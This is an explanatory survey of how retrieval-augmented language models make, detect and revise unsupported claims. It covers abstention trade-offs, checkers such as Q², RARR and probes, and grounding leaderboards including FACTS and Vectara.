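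Models differ just as widely when they have no documents to check. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 made-up names of microbe species. The prompt asked how much is known about each species and allowed "NA" for unknown ones. Models treated the species as real in 33.6% of replies, with rates from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. These figures measure how often models fail to flag gaps in their parametric knowledge, and a model that does well here could still be misled by a relevant passage that lacks the answer.

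### From a sufficiency check to an answer

A system can act on a sufficiency check in several ways, and abstaining should usually be the last one it tries. Google's search system for company documents has a model compare the question with the retrieved text and a draft answer. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, give the example of a doctor who asks about a patient's discharge medicines, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds the medicines and the diet. The check finds that the allergic reactions are missing, so the system searches again for words such as "rashes" and "adverse events".

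Rashtchian and Juan report that their system answered 90.1% of a set of multi-step questions correctly when it also had to choose between four document collections. They report accuracy gains of up to 34% over standard retrieval on tests of this kind. These figures come from a company's announcement of its own product, and the announcement doesn't separate the benefit of the sufficiency check from that of planning and repeated searching, or give the share of the remaining 9.9% that were wrong answers rather than refusals.

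If the second search also finds nothing, the system should answer the parts that the evidence supports and say which part it doesn't support. For the doctor, that means listing the medicines and the diet and adding that the search found no record of allergic reactions. Saying "the patient had no allergic reactions" would be an unsupported claim. If the evidence supports no part of the answer, the system should abstain and, where possible, tell the user what is missing.

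To find out whether all this works, a developer needs test questions both with and without sufficient evidence, and has to count unsupported answers and needless refusals together. These are some of the average rates from the paired test by Zhang and colleagues:

| Model | Answered without enough evidence | Abstained despite enough evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, no reasoning | 18.4% | 26.6% |
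| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 41.2% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 17.3% | 8.6% |

Olmo 3 7B looks best in the first column, but it refused almost half of the questions it had the evidence to answer. How much that matters depends on how often real questions lack an answer. If 100 out of 1,000 do, then at these rates Olmo would give about 29 fewer unsupported answers than Qwen3 8B with reasoning, but about 380 more needless refusals. If 500 do, it would give about 145 fewer unsupported answers and 211 more needless refusals. The test set should therefore contain about the same share of unanswerable questions as the system will meet in use. The developer can then choose the abstention threshold that gives the best total score for a given penalty $k$.

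## Finding and revising unsupported claims

A system that abstains when it has little evidence will still make some unsupported claims in the answers it gives. A checker looks for them by comparing the finished text with the evidence. A person or another program can then correct or remove the claims that fail the check.

### Checking one claim at a time

Suppose the evidence is "Thierry Henry, born in 1977, is a French football coach and former player", and a model writes, "He was born in 1977 and won the World Cup in 1998." The check takes five steps:

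1. Split the text into claims. This sentence makes two: "He was born in 1977" and "He won the World Cup in 1998".
2. Replace pronouns, so that each claim makes sense alone. "He" becomes "Thierry Henry" in both.
3. Find the evidence for each claim. Here there is only one sentence to consult, but a long document needs a search.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports each claim. It supports the year of birth but contains nothing about a World Cup.
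5. Combine the verdicts. Under a strict rule, one unsupported claim is enough to flag the whole text. A milder rule reports that one claim in two has support.

Henry did win the World Cup with France in 1998, so the unsupported half of the sentence is true, but the check tests only whether the text is faithful to its source.

A mistake in an early step can make the verdict wrong. If the splitter shortens "Henry may return to Monaco" to "Henry will return to Monaco", the judge tests a claim that the model never made. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore have their splitter keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may". They also hide the evidence from the splitter so that the evidence can't affect how the claims are worded.

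### The human standard

Researchers test a checker against human judgments, and the people making those judgments need a shared definition of support. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose such a definition, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement $s$ is attributable to a source $P$ if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to $P$, $s$".

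The reader has to interpret the statement in context. In a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, the reply "he was 25 years old" means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A source that gives his date of birth and the album's release date supports this, although the reader has to calculate his age from them.

Annotators first read the reply without the source and decide whether they can tell what it means. Then they see the source and decide whether it supports everything in the reply. If they saw the source from the start, they might use it to guess what an unclear pronoun refers to, and not notice that the reply is unclear on its own.

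Five annotators judged each example. Depending on the task, pairs of annotators agreed on whether the text was supported in 88% to 92% of cases. Their agreement with experts was lower: 86% for news summaries and 78% for answers in conversation. Some cases are hard to judge. For example, the running times of three films add up to 558 minutes, but they support a claim about the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the reader knows that these films make up the trilogy.

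*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test set for automatic checkers, with 17,790 replies that six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, wrote from supplied evidence. The models answered questions, summarised news and described businesses from structured data. Annotators marked the unsupported words, classifying them as conflicts with the evidence or additions to it, and as evident or subtle. In one evident conflict, the reply gives weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy as the best time for 3D ultrasound pictures, but the passage gives weeks 24 to 30.

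Two annotators labelled each RAGTruth reply. They agreed on 91.8% of verdicts about whole replies but only 78.8% of those about particular words. We therefore shouldn't expect a near-perfect score from a checker that has to find the exact words, because people don't fully agree on where an error begins and ends.

### Entailment classifiers and Q²

An entailment classifier is small and fast, but it can struggle with conversational replies, which mix facts with greetings, opinions and questions.

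*Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) uses questions to check a reply against the evidence. The system picks out the names and noun phrases in the reply and generates a question that each one answers. From "coffee is very acidic", it picks "coffee" and generates "What is very acidic?" A second model answers the question from the evidence, and an entailment classifier compares the two answers, so "LA" can match "Los Angeles". If the evidence contains no answer, that part of the reply scores zero. The system discards questions about "I" or "you", because personal remarks don't need support from an encyclopedia.

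In this example, the evidence describes coffee as only slightly acidic. The check catches the error if the second model finds no answer, but misses it if the model answers "coffee" anyway.

Honovich and colleagues tested Q² on 600 replies from two older *Wizard of Wikipedia* systems. Half of the replies were inconsistent with the evidence. Q² classified 77.3% of all 600 correctly, compared with 65.3% for an entailment classifier that judged each reply as a whole. It detected 86.7% of the inconsistent replies but wrongly flagged 32.1% of the consistent ones. The human annotators agreed closely on the labels, scoring 0.853 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

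### Trained verifiers and large models as judges

A developer can also ask a large language model to read the evidence and the reply and list any unsupported content. This needs no training, but Niu and colleagues found that the models available at the time flagged too many replies. In the table, precision is the share of flagged replies that did contain an error, and recall is the share of replies with errors that the checker flagged.

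| Checker | Precision, question answering | Recall, question answering | Precision, all tasks | Recall, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with a prompt | 18.8% | 84.4% | 37.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt | 33.2% | 90.6% | 46.9% | 97.9% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 35.0% | 58.0% | 49.7% | 71.9% |
| Llama 2 13B trained on RAGTruth | 61.6% | 76.3% | 76.9% | 80.7% |

SelfCheckGPT has the original model write several more replies and looks for disagreement between them, so it can miss an error that the model repeats every time. GPT-4 Turbo caught nearly every bad reply, but two-thirds of the question-answering replies it flagged were sound. The much smaller Llama 2 did best overall, partly because it had been trained on examples from the same collection as the test examples.

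Other small verifiers are trained for general use. MiniCheck and AlignScore estimate whether a text supports a claim, and HHEM, from the company Vectara, gives a whole reply one consistency score. (Public leaderboards also rely on judges of this kind.)

*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) compared several kinds of checker on the same sentences, including a removal test, which flags sentences whose probability drops only slightly when the evidence is removed. Bouke scored each sentence separately, whereas earlier versions of the test scored whole answers.

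The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a checker rates a random unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a random supported one. Guessing would score 0.5. TofuEval contains summaries of meetings, and RAGBench contains short answers to questions.

| Checker | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
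| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Language model with 14 billion parameters as judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |
| Removal test | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |

The removal test did much worse than the judge on all three sets. It was weakest on short answers, which a model can often produce from parametric knowledge. Scoring each sentence separately did help. On RAGTruth, giving every sentence the score of its whole answer lowered the AUC from 0.745 to 0.690.

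The advantage of the removal test is that it needs little computation. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.717 on RAGTruth and used about one forty-seventh of the judge's computation. But MiniCheck was far more accurate and used only about 1.7 times as much computation as the removal test did with that model. The removal test therefore makes most sense where no trained verifier suits the subject.

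The method can also remove one part of the evidence at a time to suggest which part supports a sentence. Three annotators checked its suggestions for 120 supported sentences and found that 82.5% of the suggestions gave full or partial support. A reviewer could use these suggestions to decide where to look, but not as finished citations.

### Checking long evidence in parts

A judge that reads a long document in one go may overlook a small contradiction. Yu and colleagues' RT4CHART system checks each claim twice. It first compares the claim with overlapping 25-sentence blocks of the document. If any block contradicts the claim, the provisional verdict is "contradicted". Otherwise, if at least one block supports it, the provisional verdict is "supported". The judge then reads the whole document and confirms or changes the verdict.

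The second reading helps when the support for a claim is spread across several sentences. In one of their examples, the claim is that verified new users can extend a free trial once by seven days. One sentence in the evidence limits the extension to free trials, another limits it to new users who have verified their identity, and a third gives its length. When the evidence is split into two-sentence blocks, no block contains all three facts, so the claim at first looks unsupported. The judge finds the support when it reads the full text.

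While testing the system, Yu and colleagues found that RAGTruth's labels miss many errors. An earlier relabelling of a sample of 408 replies had raised the number of marked errors from 86 to 865. When Yu and colleagues relabelled the full test set, they found errors in 1.68 times as many replies as the original labels had. Some of the flagged errors that Niu and colleagues counted as false alarms were therefore probably real.

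These are the results with the new labels:

| Checker | Precision, 408 replies | Recall, 408 replies | Precision, full test set | Recall, full test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 100% | 26.9% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| LettuceDetect | 92.1% | 23.3% | 90.7% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o mini with one prompt | 86.1% | 63.0% | not reported | not reported |
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 71.8% | 78.1% | 92.0% |

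LettuceDetect is a token tagger, a small model that labels each token as supported or unsupported. Like HHEM, it was usually right when it flagged a problem but missed most of the bad replies in the smaller set.

The paper's headline improvement of 83% is RT4CHART's gain over HHEM. A single prompt to GPT-4o mini achieved most of that gain, and splitting the text into claims added about nine points of recall. Splitting helped much more with finding the exact unsupported words, raising that score from 8.1% to 40.4%. The second reading of the full document raised recall by about six points on the smaller set but had no overall benefit on the full test set.

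The full test set may also favour RT4CHART slightly. A language model chose which of the original labels to review, and two of the system's developers made the final decisions. A random check of 70 labels they had left alone found more than 98% correct, so the effect is probably small.

Token taggers can also work without evidence. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which researchers trained GPT-2 to spot false words that another model had put into Wikipedia text. Using only the preceding text, GPT-2 labelled 71.6% of the words correctly. Always choosing the more common label would be right about 55% of the time across the whole dataset. A tagger like this can flag an implausible word, but it can't check whether a particular document supports it.

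### Signals inside the model

As a model writes, it computes vectors called hidden states at every layer. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect unsupported content from these vectors. The simplest probe multiplies the hidden state $\mathbf{h}_i$ at token $i$ by learned weights $\mathbf{w}$, adds a constant $b$ and converts the result to a probability:

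$$p(\text{token } i \text{ is unsupported})=\sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_i+b)$$

Llama 2 13B generated replies for three tasks, and three annotators labeled each reply. The table gives F1, which here combines precision and recall for whole replies. The coin is a random guesser weighted to score as well as possible. The human expert is a fourth annotator who had studied the other three annotators' labels.

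| Checker | News summaries | Conversation | Restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted coin | 43% | 79% | 71% |
| ChatGPT with a prompt | 63% | 74% | 74% |
| Human expert | 55% | 89% | 79% |
| Best probe | 75% | 94% | 90% |
| Best probe, trained on artificial errors | 66% | 83% | 71% |

On every task, the probes came closer than the expert to the three annotators' majority verdict, but the annotators themselves agreed only moderately, scoring 0.39 to 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A high F1 can also mislead. The coin baseline scored 79% on conversation because 70% of those replies contained an error.

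Probes also depend heavily on their training examples. Probes trained on artificial errors did much worse on real ones, and those trained on one task did poorly on other tasks. A developer would therefore need labelled replies for each new use.

According to Bouke, methods such as ReDeEP trace how different parts of a model use retrieved evidence and the knowledge stored in its parameters. Bouke did not test these methods because they need access to the internals of the model that wrote the text.

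In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the evidence and the reply into fragments. They then trace the model's computation backwards to build a graph that estimates how much each fragment contributed to later ones. Unsupported fragments tend to draw more on the earlier part of the reply and less on the evidence. Finally, they use a version of AlignScore to compare each fragment with the fragments that contributed most to it.

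On RAGTruth answers by Llama 2 13B, this method had an F1 of 81.8%, compared with 75.9% for the best earlier method. These figures appear to measure how well a checker identifies sound replies rather than bad ones. If so, a checker that passed every reply would score about 75%, because 590 of the 989 replies were sound. The method is slow because it has to trace the computation back for every token.

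The choice of checker depends partly on what the developer can supply:

| Checker | What it needs | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | A small trained model and fairly short evidence | Misses support that is spread over several passages |
| Q² | Models that write questions, answer them and compare the answers | Flags sound replies when it fails to find the answer in the evidence |
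| MiniCheck or HHEM | A small model trained to judge support | HHEM misses errors in replies that are mostly sound |
| Large model as judge | A prompt and at least one model call per reply | Flags sound claims |
| Token tagger | Training examples with the unsupported words marked | Misses many errors |
| Probe or reasoning graph | Access to the model's internal computation and labelled examples | Probes do badly on new tasks |
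| Removal test | Token probabilities with and without the evidence | Flags supported claims that the model could also make from memory |

### How many alarms are right

The usefulness of a checker also depends on how common errors are. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and that a checker catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the sound claims:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
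| Unsupported claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are right, or 30%. The checker is still useful, because a person can read 135 claims instead of 1,000, and the error rate among the 865 claims it passes falls from 5% to 1.2%. More generally, if $b$ is the share of claims that are unsupported, $r$ the share of those that the checker catches and $f$ the share of sound claims it flags, then

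$$\text{precision}=\frac{br}{br+(1-b)f}$$

If half of the claims were unsupported, the same checker would be right in 400 of 450 alarms, or 89%. A checker therefore looks better when researchers test it on a weak model's text. According to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the share of RAGTruth answers with an error ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama 2 7B.

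When errors are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of a checker's alarms that are right more than catching a few more errors does. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and a checker catches 40 of them but also flags 10% of the sound claims. Only 40 of its 135 alarms are right. If it flagged only 2% of the sound claims, 40 of 59 alarms would be right. If it instead caught all 50 errors but still flagged 10% of the sound claims, only 50 of 145 would be right.

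False alarms also build up when one flagged claim is enough to flag a whole reply. If a reply contains ten sound claims and the checker has an independent 10% chance of flagging each one, it will flag the reply 65% of the time.

A system can use a checker to choose between two replies instead of editing one. Niu and colleagues tried this on pairs of replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with a Llama 2 model they had trained as the checker. Choosing the reply with fewer flagged passages reduced the share of replies with errors to 5.6%, from 9.8% when choosing at random.

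If both replies contain errors, the text needs revision. Deleting every flagged claim in the example above would remove 95 sound claims along with the 40 unsupported ones. Better revision methods first try to correct each flagged claim.

### Replacing wrong names with Neural Path Hunter

In *Neural Path Hunter*, Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) used a knowledge graph to correct names in GPT-2's replies. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on conversations paired with knowledge-graph triples. With greedy decoding, about 21% of its replies contained unsupported content, mostly names that were not in the evidence.

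Correction takes three steps. A classifier called the critic first marks the names that seem wrong, and the system blanks them out. Two language models then turn each gap and its surroundings into a vector that represents the kind of entity needed there. Finally, the system compares this vector with the entities near the current topic in the knowledge graph and inserts the best match.

In one conversation about Roald Dahl, GPT-2's response listed *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man* as his books, though both are by H. G. Wells. Neural Path Hunter replaced the two titles with *The BFG* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*.

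Dziri and colleagues trained the critic on human replies that they had deliberately corrupted. In some they replaced a name with another of the same type, and in others they swapped the subject and object, producing sentences such as "Becca Fitzpatrick was written by Crescendo". On 500 replies generated by GPT-2, the critic had a precision of 83.1% and a recall of 61.0%, so it missed 39% of the unsupported content.

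Human judges then read 200 GPT-2 replies that the critic had flagged. They found unsupported content in 97.5% of the replies before correction and 56.5% after. The share they found fluent fell from 92.5% to 88.5%.

GPT-2's gain was smaller on FeQA, an automatic question-answering check, where its score rose from 26.5 to 29.0, or 9% in relative terms. The paper's headline figure of 20.35% matches the average relative gain over the three systems tested.

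When Neural Path Hunter replaced every name instead of only those the critic flagged, the FeQA score fell to 18.2, well below the score without any correction, evidently because the system replaced correct names with wrong ones. It also leaves the words around a name unchanged, so it can't repair a false statement that uses the right names.

### Searching and editing with RARR

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, correct ordinary text with evidence from the web. The system searches after the model has written its text, so it can revise the output of any model:

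1. Google's language model PaLM reads the text and writes questions that cover its claims.
2. The system searches the web with each question and keeps the most relevant excerpt of four sentences.
3. PaLM compares the answer implied by the text with the answer in the excerpt.
4. If they disagree, PaLM edits the text, changing as little as possible. The system rejects very large edits.
5. The system returns the revised text with up to five excerpts as evidence.

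In one example, the text states that the nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. The system generates a question about how often this happens, finds an article that gives two hours, and changes only the interval in the text.

The wording of a search can affect the result. One text included the claim that California produces the most peaches. The system found an article repeating that claim when it searched with the sentence itself, but found a newer article naming South Carolina when it searched with a question about which state produces the most.

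Gao and colleagues had people apply the AIS standard to each sentence before and after revision, and judge whether the new text fully kept the original's intent. The table compares RARR with EFEC, an earlier editor.

| Original text | Supported before | Supported after RARR | Intent kept by RARR | Supported after EFEC | Intent kept by EFEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to factual questions | 35.4% | 43.4% | 90.0% | 48.3% | 16.0% |
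| Reasoning in several steps | 24.5% | 31.5% | 92.6% | 51.7% | 6.0% |
| Answers in conversation | 13.2% | 28.3% | 95.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% |

EFEC produced more supported sentences, but often by shortening the text. RARR kept much more of the original but left most of its sentences without full support. These are early results, but researchers still use RARR for comparison, as in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025).

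### How revision introduces errors

An editor can raise the share of supported text by deleting true claims. In one test, a text named the head of an Indian pay commission and correctly said the commission was created in 2014, but dated its report to 2016 instead of 2015. RARR corrected the year. EFEC cut the text to one sentence about the commission's creation, which was fully supported but omitted the commission's head and its report.

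RARR can also replace a true claim with a false one. In one case, a text correctly stated that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* was broadcast on NBC from 1988. The search returned a page inviting people to watch it on MeTV, a channel that shows repeats, and RARR changed NBC to MeTV. The new claim had a source, but the source was about a much later broadcast.

Comparing the text with the evidence before editing prevents some mistaken edits. When Gao and colleagues removed this step from their system, RARR, it replaced ocean currents with ships' ballast water as the explanation for how a starfish had reached the Great Barrier Reef, based on a general statement about invasive species that did not mention the starfish. Even with the comparison, RARR edited about 10% of the factual answers that were already almost fully supported.

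Correcting one claim can also leave a later one without a basis. For example, RARR revised a passage in which Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand and therefore needs only one hand to count to five. It changed the number of fingers to four to match the evidence, but kept the conclusion. A system that revises text therefore needs to check the whole text again after each edit.

For some claims, the search finds neither support nor a contradiction. RARR tends to leave these in the text. Deleting them all would remove some true statements, including obvious ones such as "Video games require electricity", for which the search rarely finds a direct source. For medical or legal text, deletion may still be safer. In other text, the system can keep such a claim and mark it as unsupported, so readers don't assume the listed sources cover it.

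## How often current systems still make unsupported claims

Most published error rates for grounded text come from leaderboards, which give many models the same documents and use an automatic checker to find replies with unsupported claims. The detailed results below mostly date from late 2025, and developers have since released new models.

### FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a test from Google with 1,719 requests. People wrote each request about a document from the web, and the instructions tell the model to use only that document. One request is for a summary of a French hospital's findings on complications in later pregnancies.

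The documents can be up to 32,000 tokens long but average only 2,500, so the test mostly uses fairly short texts. About half of the documents are medical or legal. Jacovi and colleagues left out requests that need mathematics, complex reasoning or expert knowledge, so when a model fails, the difficulty of the question is usually not the cause.

A reply has to pass two checks, and in the first, several judge models decide whether it meets the request. If someone asks why a company's revenue fell and the model replies only that the company faced challenges, the document supports the reply, but the reply doesn't explain the fall. The original test disqualified a reply only if all three judges agreed that it was inadequate. These disqualifications lowered the scores by 1% to 5%.

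Each judge then decides whether the document supports every claim in the reply. A reply with even one unsupported claim fails, even if the claim is true, so the test measures faithfulness to the document. The final score is the share of replies that pass, averaged over the judges.

The best score in December 2024 was 83.6%, for an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, came last of nine with 61.7%. Jacovi and colleagues used judges from three companies (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) because models tend to score their own replies higher, here by an average of 3.23%.

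### What version 2 changed

In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept all the requests and documents but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and slightly revised the judges' instructions. They chose the new judges by comparing several models' verdicts on 320 replies with human verdicts. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages they published. The last column shows the share of the 320 replies that each judge passed.

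| Judge | Supported replies wrongly failed (of 252) | Unsupported replies wrongly passed (of 68) | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 78.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 1) | 3 | 58 | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o (version 1) | 29 | 48 | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (version 1) | 54 | 49 | 77.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (version 2) | 42 | 35 | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 (version 2) | 69 | 22 | 64.1% |

The old judges would have given these replies an average score of 85.9%, and the new ones 70.3%. Changing the judges therefore lowers the score by almost 16 points for the same text. The new judges catch 58% of the unsupported replies, compared with 24% for the old ones, but they also fail 22% of the supported replies, compared with 11%.

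The switch to version 2 of the FACTS Grounding benchmark probably explains most of an apparent decline in Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists 87.8% for a June 2025 preview of the model, released before version 2 came out. Under version 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%.

It also means that a score of 70% in version 2 is not good evidence that 30% of the replies contain an unsupported claim. People found a problem in only about 21% of the 320 test replies. The leaderboard probably makes these models look somewhat worse than they are, but one can't just add nine points to every score, because the judges may make different mistakes on other models' replies.

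### The grounding score and the suite score

In December 2025 Google made FACTS Grounding part of a suite of four tests. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) puts Gemini 3 Pro first with 68.8%, but this is an average over all four. The other tests ask factual questions that a model has to answer from memory, questions that it can answer with a search tool, and questions about images. These are some of the results:

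| Model | Grounding | Search | Memory | Images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 83.8% | 76.4% | 46.1% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.9% | 63.2% | 46.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 77.7% | 55.8% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 74.8% | 57.1% | 39.9% | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 73.2% | 30.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 62.4% | 43.2% | 41.8% | 49.4% |

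Gemini 3 Pro's grounding score is close to its average, but the two numbers measure different things. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest grounding score of the 15 models, 5.2 points above Gemini 3 Pro's. That gap is larger than the margins of error, which are about two points for each score.

Gemini 3 Pro won overall because it was much better at searching and at recalling facts. Google DeepMind reports that its errors fell by 55% on the search test and 35% on the memory test compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But its failures on the grounding test rose by about a fifth, so the average would have misled someone choosing between the two models to answer questions about contracts. The problem with the average is even clearer for o3, which came fifth in the suite despite having the second-lowest grounding score.

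Google designed the tests, makes the leading models and supplies one of the two grounding judges. It also owns Kaggle, which runs the leaderboard. The judges' preference for related models could have raised the Gemini and GPT scores a little. But it can't be the main reason for those scores, because o3 and GPT-5.1 did badly even with a judge from OpenAI, and the average preference that Jacovi and colleagues measured was much smaller than most of the gaps in the table.

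### Vectara's summarisation leaderboard

Vectara, which sells software for retrieval-based systems, has run a hallucination leaderboard since 2023. The company's products include HHEM, the detector that scores the leaderboard, and a tool that corrects hallucinations, so it has a commercial interest in people taking the problem seriously.

The original version of the leaderboard used short articles, with a median length of about 217 words. As Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, each model had to summarise the articles using only what they contained, and HHEM measured the share of summaries with unsupported content. By 2025 the leaderboard covered more than 130 models.

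HHEM is a small model and is often wrong. Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, tested the open version on four sets of summaries that people had labelled. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound summaries a checker passes and the share of bad ones it catches. Random guessing would score 50%. HHEM averaged 65.8% when it judged whole summaries, and the best of the other checkers, GPT-4o with a prompt, averaged 77.4%.

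The hardest of the four sets was FaithBench, which has 75 articles with ten model-written summaries of each. Its creators picked articles on which automatic checkers had disagreed, including HHEM, so the results are worse than one would expect on ordinary articles. By a majority of the annotators' labels, the 750 summaries divide as follows:

| Verdict | Summaries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted or unsupported content | 396 | 52.8% |
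| Questionable content | 67 | 8.9% |
| Added content that is true but not in the article | 84 | 11.2% |
| Consistent with the article | 203 | 27.1% |

Whether the true additions count as errors makes a difference of 11 points here.

Tamber and colleagues then built a better judge, FaithJudge. Before it assesses a summary, it is given other summaries of the same article with the errors people marked in them. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, it reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on FaithBench, compared with 68.8% for the best checker without such examples. It caught 322 of the 396 bad summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones. It works only on articles whose summaries people have already annotated, so testing a new model on those articles takes no further annotation, but testing on new documents does.

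A separate leaderboard uses FaithJudge to check summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data for hallucinations. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), 6.26% of replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash contained hallucinations, compared with 6.65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.94% for GPT-4.1 and 16.05% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The highest of the twelve rates listed was 20.74%, for Qwen2.5 72B.

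### The harder version

By late 2025 the leading models had similar scores on the original leaderboard, so Vectara replaced its roughly 1,000 articles with 7,731 new ones of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are complex, including a passage from a technical manual about how a processor starts up. Vectara instructs the model not to infer anything or use its own knowledge, and to keep the summary under a fifth of the article's length.

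A commercial version of HHEM gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusals don't count as errors, so a model could lower its hallucination rate by declining to summarise difficult articles. The leaderboard therefore also gives the share of articles each model summarised, and its list of the best 25 models includes only those that summarised at least 95%.

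Error rates rose for the top models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. The newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. Rates were higher on complex articles than on simple ones and generally rose with length, as they did in Roig's tests.

With so many articles, chance accounts for less than one point either way in a rate of 13.6%. The checker's mistakes matter more.

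### Whether reasoning models do worse

Reasoning models did badly as a group on Vectara's harder leaderboard. Vectara names Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 as "thinking" models with hallucination rates above 10%.

The comparison doesn't show that reasoning is the cause, because these models also differ from the leaders in size and training. Summary length could also be part of the explanation. Suppose each claim in a summary has an independent 1% chance of being unsupported. A summary with five claims will contain at least one unsupported claim 4.9% of the time, and one with fifteen claims 14.0% of the time. A model that writes fuller summaries can therefore have a much higher rate even if its individual claims are no more likely to be unsupported. The leaderboard gives the average length of each model's summaries but doesn't adjust the rates for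 it.

Models that reason before answering have had mixed results on FACTS Grounding. In the first results, o1-mini and o1-preview had the two lowest scores, and o3 and o4-mini had the two lowest in version 2. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were among the best models in version 2.

Running the same model with reasoning on and off is a fairer test. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning made Qwen3 8B answer more often without enough evidence but helped Qwen3.6-27B follow passages that contradicted common knowledge. Reasoning probably both helps a model use the evidence it has and makes it more likely to add claims where evidence is missing. If a summary prompt forbids inference, those additions would count as errors.

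### Why rates from different tests cannot be ranked together

In results from the last two months of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had an error rate of 13.6% on Vectara's harder leaderboard and failed 31.0% of the requests in FACTS Grounding. Both tests use documents of up to 32,000 tokens and count a reply as a failure if it contains even one unsupported claim.

Vectara's test requires a concise summary, while FACTS Grounding requires a long answer to a particular request, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake. FACTS Grounding also counts an inadequate reply as a failure, whereas Vectara leaves out refusals. The models used as judges make different kinds of errors too. GPT-5 wrongly rejected more than a quarter of the supported replies in the FACTS check, while HHEM, in Yu and colleagues' test, mostly erred by accepting unsupported ones.

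Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 perform about equally on FACTS Grounding, scoring 69.0% and 69.6%. But if a buyer compared Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% on another test with GPT-5's 30.4% failure rate on FACTS Grounding, Gemini 3 Pro would seem more than twice as reliable.

### Answers written with live search

The tests described so far give the model the right document, but a model using live search also has to find one. The search test in the FACTS suite has 1,884 questions, most of which require several facts. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers, and another for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*.

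All the models use the same search engine, Brave, so differences between search engines don't affect the results. Three people checked that each question has a single correct answer that is unlikely to change within five years. Cheng and colleagues also removed the questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Gemini 2.0 Flash then compares each reply with the known answer. The last column here is what remains after the correct answers and the abstentions:

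| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 4.4% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 9.1% | 13.2% |
| Grok 4 | 75.3% | 5.4% | 19.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.2% | 16.9% | 9.9% |
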